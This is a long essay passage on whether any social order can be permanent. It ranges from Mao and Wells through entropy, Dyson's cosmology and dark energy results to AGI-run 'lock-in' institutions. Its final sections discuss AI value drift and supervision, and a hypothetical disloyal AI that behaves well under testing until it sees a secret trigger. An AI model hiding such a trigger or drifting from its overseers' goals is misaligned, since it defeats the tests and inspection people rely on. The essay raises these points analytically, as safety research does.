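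A theory of change was only partly to blame for all this. Mao also wanted to defeat rivals who had gained influence after the Great Leap Forward, and he could probably have found another justification. To get from "no society is final" to attacks on teachers, he also needed the idea that change comes when one side destroys the other. In 1964 he explained "synthesis", the stage at which opposites come together, by describing how his armies had swallowed up the Nationalist armies, "big fish eating little fish". Yang Xianzhen, a Party philosopher, had suggested that opposites can combine into a unity, and that summer the press began a fierce campaign against him for playing down struggle.

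Mao also exempted his own authority from the doctrine. Any institution, including schools, ministries and Party committees, could turn into its opposite, but nobody could safely suggest that Mao had. Wells's samurai likewise revise everything except their own right to revise, though the result is much gentler, partly because they have juries and a written Rule. In both cases a doctrine of change gives extra power to whoever decides what should change next. The Party recognised part of the problem in 1981, five years after Mao's death, in a resolution that called the theory of continued revolution mistaken and held him chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution.

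### What each argument needs

If a communist society kept all its important institutions unchanged for a hundred million years, Mao would be wrong, because his argument depends on the claim that no state of society is final. Wells would not be refuted, because he needs only the practical claim that planners should leave room for correction, since they can't know that they have got everything right. The society's founders might simply have been lucky. Zhang could also be right, provided that people in this society went on suffering as well as enjoying themselves.

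If a society went on changing forever while pain steadily disappeared and pleasure grew, Wells would be delighted, and Mao could hardly object that it lacked new stages. But Zhang's argument would fail, because it depends on good and evil growing together, not on how long any condition lasts.

Zhang's claim is the only one of the three that would rule out a perfected society even briefly, but it is also the one the evidence most clearly contradicts. Mao's would rule out any permanent society, but he gave no good reason to believe it. The claim Wells needs is easily the best supported, since planners have made mistakes in every society on record. It gives the founders of a permanent order a reason to let other people correct them, but it doesn't show that such an order is impossible. Wells gave the power to make corrections only to the samurai.

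## What entropy rules out

The Utopian in Wells's novel defied the physics of his day by refusing to accept that humanity will end when the Sun grows cold. Lord Kelvin had argued in 1862 that people could not count on the Sun's light for many more millions of years. Physicists now expect the Sun to shine for billions more years, but they still accept the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

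Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same at a coarse level of description. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, *S* = *k* ln *W*, *W* is the number of full states *s* that share a description *D*(*s*), and *k* is a constant. Far more arrangements of the same bricks look like rubble than look like a courthouse, so random disturbances tend to turn courthouses into rubble and hardly ever do the reverse. The second law of thermodynamics is therefore statistical. The entropy of an isolated system can fall, but this is extremely unlikely for anything large enough to see.

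### Why order can last while the Sun shines

An isolated system exchanges no energy or matter with its surroundings. Cities are not isolated, and neither is a refrigerator, which lowers the entropy of the food inside it by using electricity and warming the kitchen. The Earth also exports entropy. It absorbs sunlight from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and radiates nearly the same amount of energy into space at an average of about 255 kelvin. The entropy that heat carries is roughly its energy divided by its temperature, so the outgoing heat carries more than twenty times as much entropy as the incoming sunlight. Plants, animals and builders can create order on Earth as long as the entropy they produce stays within that difference.

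An ordered system can stay in a steady state, like Heraclitus's river, if it gets rid of entropy as fast as it produces it. A crystal in cold, stable surroundings is already in its preferred state and can last without upkeep. The Nyāya philosophers suspected as much when they refused to assume that crystals are constantly renewed. Because of the second law, things that are out of balance with their surroundings, such as living bodies, heated houses and working courts, run down without upkeep.

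### What upkeep costs

The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) estimated in *Time without end* that a human being uses about 200 watts of power. Ten billion people would use two trillion watts, about a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farming, transport and building repairs would add a good deal, but an order on Earth would still have plenty of energy for upkeep.

Keeping records also takes a minimum amount of energy, which Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Suppose a memory cell could hold either a 0 or a 1, and someone resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. By the second law, at least that much entropy must appear elsewhere. If it appears as heat at temperature *T*, the reset takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹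 joules. Anyone who keeps correcting errors in an archive has to use this energy, because their notes on past errors will eventually fill the available space and need to be erased.

Landauer's limit sets a tiny minimum for the energy needed to erase information. An archive of 10²⁴ bits would fill more than a hundred billion terabyte drives, yet erasing and rewriting all of it once a year would take a minimum of about 2,900 joules, less than one food calorie. Even if real machines used a million times the minimum, they would need only about 90 watts on average. The limit is therefore no obstacle to a lasting order while energy is plentiful, but it becomes important when the supply is finite and the order is supposed to last forever.

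### How long the supply lasts

The Sun grows about 10 per cent brighter every billion years, and within one or two billion years the Earth will probably be too hot to keep its oceans. In about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core. It will then swell into a red giant and may swallow the Earth. A perfected order would not have to end with the Earth if its members could move to another star.

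Stars will eventually stop forming too, because galaxies will run out of gas. Estimates of when this will happen range from about one trillion to a hundred trillion years from now. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, but Dyson calculated that even these will be cold in about 10¹⁴ years. The last four rows of this table also follow his estimates.

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Earth becomes too hot for oceans | 1–2 × 10⁹ |
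| Sun becomes a red giant | 5–8 × 10⁹ |
| Star formation ends | 10¹²–10¹⁴ |
| Passing stars have pulled planets away from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
| Most stars have escaped from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| Solid rock has flowed like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ |
| The largest black holes have evaporated | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Even at absolute zero, atoms in a rock occasionally slip past one another by quantum tunnelling. Dyson estimated that over 10⁶⁵ years, any large enough rock would flow into a sphere, erasing any inscription on it. Even an untouched stone therefore lacks static permanence in the strictest sense. Dyson assumed that protons, which are part of every atom, never decay. If they do, matter will break up sooner, though experiments suggest that protons last for at least 10³⁴ years on average.

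### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Dyson asked whether life could continue after the stars went out, with only a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so minds could move from flesh into something better suited to the cold. He accepted that life must end if this assumption was wrong.

He also assumed that a mind copied into a body at half the temperature, in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each thought would use half as much energy, because the energy needed to produce a given amount of entropy is proportional to temperature. With half as many thoughts per second, the mind would need a quarter of the power. A society that kept cooling could make the same amount of energy last longer and longer.

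Such a mind would eventually have trouble getting rid of its waste heat. The rate at which it produces heat falls with the square of its temperature, but the maximum rate at which a body with a fixed number of electrons can radiate heat falls with the cube. Below some temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. It would have to stop cooling there, and at a constant temperature it would use up any finite store of energy.

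Dyson's solution was for a society to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and sleeping for the rest, while radiating heat throughout. Suppose its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, where *t* is the age of the universe. The amount of thinking per year then falls as *t*⁻²ᵖ, and energy use falls as *t*⁻³ᵖ. Over all future time, total thinking is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if *p* is greater than 1/3. Both conditions hold when 1/3 < *p* ≤ 1/2, and Dyson chose 3/8.

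With that choice, total experience grows as the fourth root of time, so doubling it would take until the universe was sixteen times as old. But the society would never stop thinking. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson also worried about memory, because a digital memory built from a finite number of atoms eventually fills up. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one had to erase all trace of one's origins. He suggested storing information in a quantity that can take any value, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, people could measure the angle to more and more digits, so the memory's capacity would grow without limit, though extremely slowly.

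### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argued that Dyson's plan fails if dark energy is a cosmological constant, meaning its density stays the same as space expands.

In a universe that expands this way, nothing beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, can ever reach a given observer, so each civilisation can draw on only a finite region. Krauss and Starkman put the horizon at about 18 billion light years. In roughly 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters more than 5,000-fold. After a little over two trillion years, the wavelength of that light will be greater than the width of the horizon, so nobody will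 be able to detect it.

The horizon also gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. At the expansion rate cosmologists expect in the far future, this is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, just above absolute zero. Nothing can stay colder than its surroundings without using energy for refrigeration, so the energy needed for a thought can't keep falling. If every thought needs at least some fixed amount of energy, a finite store allows only a finite number of thoughts.

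Krauss and Starkman thought Dyson's plan would fail even without accelerating expansion. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Like the safeguards in the Buddhist argument, the clock needs a safeguard of its own. The clock might still last forever if the risk at each sleep shrank fast enough, but Krauss and Starkman say its reliability can't improve without limit because the supply of parts is finite.

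Their most general argument is that a finite system can't have infinitely many different thoughts, because it has only a finite number of distinguishable states. It could go on rearranging the same data, and if it erased nothing, it might even do so without using energy. "While an existence, even nirvana, might be possible without this," they write, they would not call it life. A designer of a permanent order who wanted every generation to live just like the last would not object to repetition, but its people would still have to forget things to make room for new ones, and forgetting uses energy.

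Dyson conceded, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), that his original plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but he replied that analog minds could escape the argument about digital ones. That may answer the objection about a finite number of states, but it is harder to see how it gets around the temperature floor, because thermal noise limits how precisely anyone can read an analog quantity. On present knowledge, Krauss and Starkman have the stronger argument if dark energy is constant.

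### Is dark energy constant?

Since 2024 several surveys have found hints that dark energy changes over time. Cosmologists test this by combining three kinds of measurement: the radiation left over from the early universe, a pattern in the spacing of galaxies that serves as a ruler, and the brightness of exploding stars (supernovae). *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a survey of millions of galaxies, reports a preference for changing dark energy of about three sigma when it combines its ruler with the early radiation. If dark energy were constant, data this surprising would occur by chance about 1 time in 370. Physicists usually want five sigma, or about 1 in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

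Adding supernova data gave 4.2 sigma in 2025, but better calibration has since weakened the result. Two members of the collaborations behind the data put it at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026). They translate 3.2 sigma into odds of only 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, and give the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined two large supernova samples into one of 2,884 and found 3.3 sigma, or 3.1 by another statistical method. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how probable the two models are, only weakly favours changing dark energy. These results use much of the same data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

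Cosmologists interpret this evidence differently. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah point out that the model in which dark energy changes requires it to have grown denser for a time before thinning, which simple theories don't allow. The Euclid space telescope's first large data release came out in November 2026, but the measurements cosmologists need from it are not due until June 2027, according to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026).

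Whether dark energy is constant matters a good deal to Dyson's plan. If it is, the expansion rate levels off and the temperature floor remains forever. In the model of changing dark energy that Lahav and Shah plot, matter dominates again in about six billion years and the expansion rate falls towards zero, so the floor disappears. That would remove Krauss and Starkman's strongest objection, though the problems of the broken alarm clock and the finite number of states would remain. But the model's formula is a simple fit to the past, and nobody knows whether it holds for the next ten billion years, let alone the next 10¹⁰⁰.

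Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". Lahav and Shah say that the data don't favour models in which this happens. A collapse would hardly allow an eternal order either, since Dyson thought that the heat would kill any life in a collapsing universe.

### Heat death and the doctrines

If expansion continues and usable energy runs out, the universe approaches heat death, when entropy is at its maximum and nothing can do work. Particles may still drift, which would keep the full state *s*(*t*) changing. But a description *D* that records only things like stars, cities or institutions stays the same forever, because no such things exist anymore.

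The second law gives a reason to expect an order's conditions to fail, which the early Buddhist argument lacked. Any order that needs upkeep needs usable energy, and the supply within reach is probably finite. Such an order could last forever only if it reduced its energy use fast enough to keep the total finite, as Dyson proposed. The total risk stays limited in the same way in the dynasty where each good king halves the risk of a bad successor. Constant dark energy would rule out Dyson's plan by setting a minimum energy for every thought. The second law and a finite energy supply therefore support the claim that orders needing upkeep will end.

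Heat death would also undermine the claim that there is no final state, because it would be one. The Yijing's Sequence commentary would be wrong about why the book can't end with "already complete", because noticeable events would eventually stop. Heraclitus's fire would go out without rekindling, and the early Buddhist worlds would eventually stop re-forming. Mao would be right about destruction but wrong to expect new things to keep emerging.

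Dyson's view is closer to the impermanence doctrines. He concluded from his table of very slow events that "in the open cosmology, history has no end". But that is a large claim to draw from a finite list, and many of the listed events are forms of decay or breakup.

The doctrines don't simply repeat what physicists say about entropy, because the second law has a direction that the Yijing's changes lack. A universe that has run down stays that way, whereas in the Yijing bad periods end as well as good ones.

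### Could everything come back?

A defender of endless change could appeal to a theorem Henri Poincaré published in 1890. Under this theorem, a system confined within limits will almost always return arbitrarily close to its starting state. If the universe is such a system, heat death would last a very long time but eventually end.

In the proof, each full state of the system is a point in a space of finite volume *V*, and a small region of volume *v* surrounds the starting state. As the system follows the laws of mechanics, this region moves through the space without changing volume. If its positions at successive moments never overlapped, their total volume would exceed *V* after more than *V*/*v* moments. So two of them must overlap, say those at moments 3 and 10. Running the laws backwards by three moments shows that the region at moment 7 overlaps the region at the start, so some states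 near the start return there. A little more work shows that almost all of them do, again and again.

Ernst Zermelo used the theorem against Boltzmann in 1896, arguing that entropy can't always increase if a system eventually returns close to its starting state. Boltzmann answered that the wait would be far too long to matter. If 100 gas molecules in a box rearranged themselves at random a billion times a second, they would all be in the left half about once every 40 trillion years. For the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, the wait in years would have billions of billions of digits.

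The theorem also applies only if the system is isolated, its laws stay the same, and its possible states fit within a finite volume. An idealized gas in a sealed box meets these conditions. A universe that expands forever may not, because particles that can always move farther apart may never come back together. In quantum mechanics, recurrence requires discrete energy levels, which a system has in a closed box but not in open space.

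Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued in 2002 that if dark energy is constant, the region inside a horizon may behave like a sealed system with a finite number of states. If so, it would eventually recur, after a time whose exponent is about 10¹²⁰. Constant dark energy would prevent Freeman Dyson's society from thinking forever, but this recurrence might eventually bring the society back. Other physicists doubt that the region would recur, partly because empty space may be unstable and change into something else first.

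If recurrence is real, the claim that no state is final is true. The claim that orders end is also true, because recurrence brings them back only after they have ended. Like the repeated hexagrams, the universe would keep leaving every state and returning to it, but it would spend almost all its time in states that look like heat death. Recurrence would give a founder little reason to be pleased, because the returning city would be only a copy by the Nyāya philosophers' standard for remade pots. Its citizens would also have no record of the earlier city, unless chance had produced one.

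### Billions of years, but probably not forever

Physics therefore probably rules out an everlasting order, but dark energy may fade and the known laws may be incomplete. Krauss and Starkman also allow that a civilisation might conceivably send information into a newly created universe, though they call this far more speculative than the rest of their argument.

An order could last an enormously long time before any of that matters. One that stayed on Earth could have about a billion years, and one that moved to small, slow-burning stars could have trillions. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the energy within reach could in principle support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. The Carolina constitution lasted a few decades and ended for reasons unrelated to the universe's supply of usable energy.

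Nobody could have worked out these limits from an impermanence doctrine. The argument from dependence would work equally well in a universe with an endless supply of usable energy, where an order might never have to stop. Nor can it be used to calculate how long an order will last. The lifespans of the Buddhist heavens don't follow from it, and neither does Plato's number follow from his rule about beginnings and endings. Astronomers got their figures by measuring how much fuel the Sun has and how fast it burns.

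## Institutions run by AI that could last for millions of years

Carolina's constitution, like most later ones, ended for human reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove many of those reasons by doing the work people have always done in governments, armies and courts.

The paper is mainly about whether such an institution is feasible, and much less about whether anyone will create one. It assumes AI systems that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With such systems, it argues, founders could preserve detailed values without loss and staff an institution that faithfully pursues them. If most of the world's military and economic powers backed it, the institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The argument applies equally to good and bad values, so the institution's purpose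 might be to keep decisions democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons or to make everyone revere a particular religion.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future. Human extinction is one example. Another is *global value lock-in*, in which powerful actors who might have ended up with many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set and become very unlikely to adopt any others.

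The philosopher Toby Ord's older definition says that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. It doesn't make clear for whom change has to be impossible. Rulers might be able to repeal a law, for example, but have minds that someone designed so that they would never want to.

By their definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the result of the contest could still affect everything that followed. Lock-in is therefore compatible with the claim that there is no final state, because a locked-in world's conditions can keep changing forever within the same narrow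 range.

### How the institution would work

Written constitutions don't cover every question that later comes up, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in minds instead, either by copying human brains into software or by building AI systems that have questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. When a new problem came up, officials could run the stored mind and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States constitution. Plato's city also needed people who understood its constitution as the founders did, but it had to breed and educate them in every generation, which is much less reliable than copying a file.

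Engineers can reduce computer errors by having several machines do the same calculation and taking the majority answer. Suppose each machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three machines, the majority answer is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Each further pair of machines divides the error rate by nearly 30.

An institution that lasts longer performs more operations, so it has more chances to err. If it performs *w* operations, the error rate per operation must fall in proportion to 1/*w* to keep the expected number of errors constant. Since the error rate falls exponentially as machines are added, the number of machines needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *w*. In this example, performing a million times as many operations would take only eight to ten more machines at each step.

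An earthquake can destroy every machine in a building at once, so errors in machines kept together aren't independent. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep copies all over the Earth and eventually in space, and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Error correction doesn't prevent value drift, the unintended change of goals over time. As *value drift*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, points out, an AI system might start to interpret its goals differently as it learns about the world. Its hardware could be working perfectly throughout. Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions:

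- Systems that don't need long memories return frequently to an earlier state that supervisors have thoroughly tested.
- Systems that do need experience, such as those doing research, work under supervisors that have seen much less of the material and must approve every result.
- For important decisions, officials start many copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts.
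- Investigators look for short, accurate summaries of what an experienced system has come to believe, and check whether its less experienced version would be alarmed by them.

Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Ord estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that one would kill off humanity or permanently end civilisation this century. AI systems don't catch diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills plants, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust cleared.

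The remaining threats are human enemies and rival AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its own systems would produce its energy and command its forces, so the population couldn't bring it down by going on strike. It could also watch anyone who might be dangerous. In 2022, renting computer hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, full-time AI monitoring of eight billion people, with one such system per person, would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer. They also doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone all the time. It might be enough to stop people from building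 weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

### How confident they are

The authors consider their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, and are somewhat less certain of those about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop developing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they put the probability that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more. The probability that such a society will exist is lower.

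They make three exceptions. The institution might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. It would eventually exhaust the usable energy within reach. And something unexpected might happen in physics, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years.

### The roulette ball

Earlier political orders that claimed permanence have a very poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. MacAskill discusses the general objection that civilisation has always been in flux, so people should expect it to keep changing.

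MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a long history of change proves there will be more, which is Baka's mistake in reverse. But a roulette ball stops because friction uses up its energy and nobody pushes it again, whereas a river keeps receiving energy. To show that society is more like the ball, MacAskill needs reasons to think that whatever drives social change will run out.

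MacAskill gives several reasons why past institutions ended and why future ones might last. People die, and they can't precisely determine the next generation's values. But digital minds need not age, and designers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, which will probably make up most of the beings people create. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. New technology has also upset many established orders, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. That would stop if people reached "technological maturity", the point at which they had discovered every major technology. Conquest might end too, if one power ruled the world or if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

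The evidence is mixed on how much leaders' mortality destabilizes regimes. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons before aging removes them. Immortality would then do little to preserve a regime unless loyal AI systems also prevented coups.

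A long history of change can even be a reason to expect lock-in. Karnofsky observes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a society opposed to lock-in has repeated chances to change its position, while a few years under a government that favours lock-in could lock the society in indefinitely. If the chance of entering an inescapable condition is 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of avoiding it for a million years is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The modified sequence of hexagrams stopped at "already complete" for the same reason. But the calculation assumes that an inescapable condition exists and that the chance of entering it doesn't shrink.

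### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill also argues that rulers could start without a complete method for lasting forever. Suppose that a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. It might use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers could pass the point of no return well before anyone had the technology to keep an order stable for a million years.

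He thinks this may already be possible, because AGI could arrive within a few years or decades and bring the other technologies soon afterwards. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself rapidly accelerates AI progress, will start within ten years. The American founders' values have survived in a recognisable form for about 250 years, and if the United States leads in AI, its institutions could preserve them for much longer.

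After *n* rounds of doubling, the government has lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, so it passes a million years in the seventeenth round. But it has to succeed in every round. If its chance of success is 95 per cent each time, its chance of completing seventeen rounds is about 42 per cent, and its chance of completing all future rounds is zero. This is true even though the yearly risk roughly halves from one round to the next, because each round is twice as long as the last. To have a chance of lasting forever, the government must make each round as a whole safer than the one before.

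### When small risks add up to certainty

If an order faces the same risk *h* in every century, it lasts 1/*h* centuries on average. At Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000, it would last a million years on average, and its chance of lasting at least that long would be 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, an order would need a risk of about 1 in 14 billion per century.

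Now suppose the risk starts much higher, at 10 per cent in the first century, but halves every century after that. The risks are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which add up to no more than 20 per cent. The chance of failing at some point can't be greater than this total, so the order has at least an 80 per cent chance of never failing. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, gives about 81 per cent.

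A shrinking risk of failure isn't always enough for an order to last forever. Suppose the risk in each century is 10 per cent divided by the century's number, so it is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second and about 3.3 per cent in the third. These risks shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the order will almost certainly fail eventually.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a trillion years | Chance of lasting forever |
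|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that | 37% | 9% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As long as no single century brings certain failure, an order has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its risks over all centuries add up to a finite total. This rule gives the exact condition under which something that can fail eventually will, which the Buddhist argument from dependence lacked. In the last row of the table, the risk never reaches zero, but the order still probably lasts forever.

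Uncertainty about the risk also makes very long survival more likely. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an institution faces a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and a 20 per cent chance that its risk is negligible. The average risk is 1 in 12,500 per century, and a constant risk at that level would make surviving a trillion years practically impossible. But the institution's actual chance of lasting that long is about 20 per cent, because it survives if its risk is negligible. To dismiss the possibility of a trillion-year institution, a critic therefore has to be nearly certain, rather than just think it likely, that its risk won't become negligible.

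### Do institutions rot?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the risks would shrink. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he objects that immortality doesn't bring stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as bodies do, yet it "consistently rots".

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay the way software does. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each later change is then more expensive, and the owners eventually discard the program and write another. Legal systems also become more tangled with time, though reformers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

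The statistics he cites don't show old institutions becoming safer. A firm's chance of dying in a given year doesn't seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reported in 2023 that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. If the risk of an order run by AI ending began at 1 in 10,000 per century and rose by that amount every century, half of all such orders would end within about 12,000 years, compared with 690,000 years if the risk stayed constant.

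Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer to software rot. Programs rot because people modify them, so an untouched copy in storage doesn't rot, and an institution can restore it to remove all the accumulated complications at once. But the restored program has to work in a world that has changed since the institution stored it. The institution must therefore either prevent the world from changing or keep modifying its software, which could make the software rot again.

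Hanson also thinks that a world government would lose the pressure of competition. Industries with many firms keep innovating, but innovation is much slower where a few firms dominate. Heraclitus anticipated this point in his defence of strife, as did Wells in his history of states, but neither had to consider a regime that could restore its officials from a backup. The backup would protect the founders' values but wouldn't supply new ideas if the old methods stopped working.

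### When the founders' words stop fitting the world

Suppose the founders want to preserve democracy and tell the stored judge that every person must have one vote. Later, people learn to copy digital minds. If a citizen makes a million copies of herself the day before an election, does she have a million votes? The judge can't decide until someone explains copying to it, and the explanation may influence the ruling.

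Finnveden and colleagues recognise the problem, which the AI researcher Peter de Blanc called an "ontological crisis". A goal is stated in terms of other concepts, and if those concepts change, it isn't clear what happens to the goal. They ask how anyone could tell drift from an appropriate response to new information. One sign of drift is that the judge contradicts something the founders stated clearly. Another is that its verdict depends on the order of the arguments, which should be irrelevant by the judge's own standards.

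Their other test is whether a less informed version of the judge would reject the new view after hearing an accurate summary of it. But that version might also reject a good conclusion, so the test protects the founders' mistakes along with their other opinions. For example, a summary of the case for abolishing slavery would presumably have alarmed Carolina's Proprietors.

Comparing many copies of an AI doesn't solve this problem either. Majority voting works when errors are independent, but the copies have the same blind spots. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all share a mistake, using a million copies doesn't reduce it. Giving them different evidence helps only with mistakes that depend on the evidence.

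Of the older writers, Wells comes closest to this objection, with his claim that no set of categories will fit people perfectly and forever. The early Buddhists' third mark of the conditioned, alteration while a thing persists, also describes the danger well. An institution could keep its name, its files and the exact wording of its goals while coming to pursue something its founders would not recognise. Its rulings might become arbitrary while its power remained secure, so the objection doesn't imply that the institution would collapse.

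### Stability by halting philosophy

An institution that was sufficiently concerned about drift could avoid the situations that cause it. According to Finnveden and colleagues, it could build simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from everyone else. If it had to decide a case without understanding it, it could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic. It could also stop investigating philosophical questions and prevent the rest of the world from doing so. Even incoherent values might then last, because the institution would let nobody discover the incoherence.

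Banning possible sources of change is an old way to preserve institutions. Carolina's drafters banned commentary on their constitution, and the guardians in Plato's *Republic* watch for new kinds of music. AI would mainly make such bans much easier to enforce.

The authors hope that few institutions would choose this course, but they admit that their argument may depend on some institutions choosing it more than it first appears. Institutions that kept thinking about ethics might all eventually reach similar conclusions, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to keep thinking about ethics could preserve whatever values their founders happened to have.

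Halting technology as well would nearly eliminate the need to interpret old values in new situations. But an institution that did so too early couldn't leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. It could therefore last for millions of years in complete stagnation, but lasting a trillion years would require space travel. The founders could develop the technology first and stop afterwards, but they would then have to prevent drift during a period of very rapid change, when it is probably hardest to prevent.

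Stagnation is also risky because a question that the institution refuses to study may concern a real danger. The Great Commentary and Wells both held that a government must adapt to last, but they assumed that circumstances would keep changing. An institution that controlled the whole planet could prevent many of the changes that destroyed earlier states, but only if it knew about the dangers.

### Can anyone build a loyal AI system?

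The argument assumes that people can align AI systems, meaning make them competently pursue their intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think founders would need to solve only an easier version of this problem. Human-level systems would be good enough, so nobody would have to align a superhuman one. The systems' values could differ slightly from the founders', since human successors' values would too. The systems could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster, unaligned competitors.

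The institution gains that last advantage only once it is dominant. Until then, it can't forbid anything, and its founders may have to rely on whatever systems help them win. The authors accept that if people deploy AGI widely before solving the alignment problem, they may never get another chance to solve it.

As of October 2026, nobody has a method that reliably aligns advanced AI systems. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that AI safety research was once largely theoretical and now has many concrete projects with clear goals.

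*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They hold that knowing how training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. That would be a greater problem for an institution that lasted a million years, because it would spend nearly all of that time in circumstances its trainers had never seen.

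Frequent testing would help, but testers can't produce every situation. For example, a disloyal system might behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could easily check but the testers couldn't calculate. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore also give supervisors tools to inspect a system's internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could make its systems transparent enough.

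A scenario on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, describes how an AI's values could drift despite routine repairs. Developers give an AI agent a long-term memory so that it can do months of research. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something such as democracy has changed, and it can't tell why. The developers retrain it whenever they see a problem. Although the case is imagined, it describes a real difficulty with resetting such an agent, because the experience that might change its values also makes it useful.

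If AI supervisors approve their own successors, they could pass on a flaw that they can't see, as the guardians of Plato's city did. Plato's city had no judge from before the mistake, but an AI-run institution can have one if it keeps an unaltered copy of the original supervisor. The copy helps only if the original did not have the flaw too.

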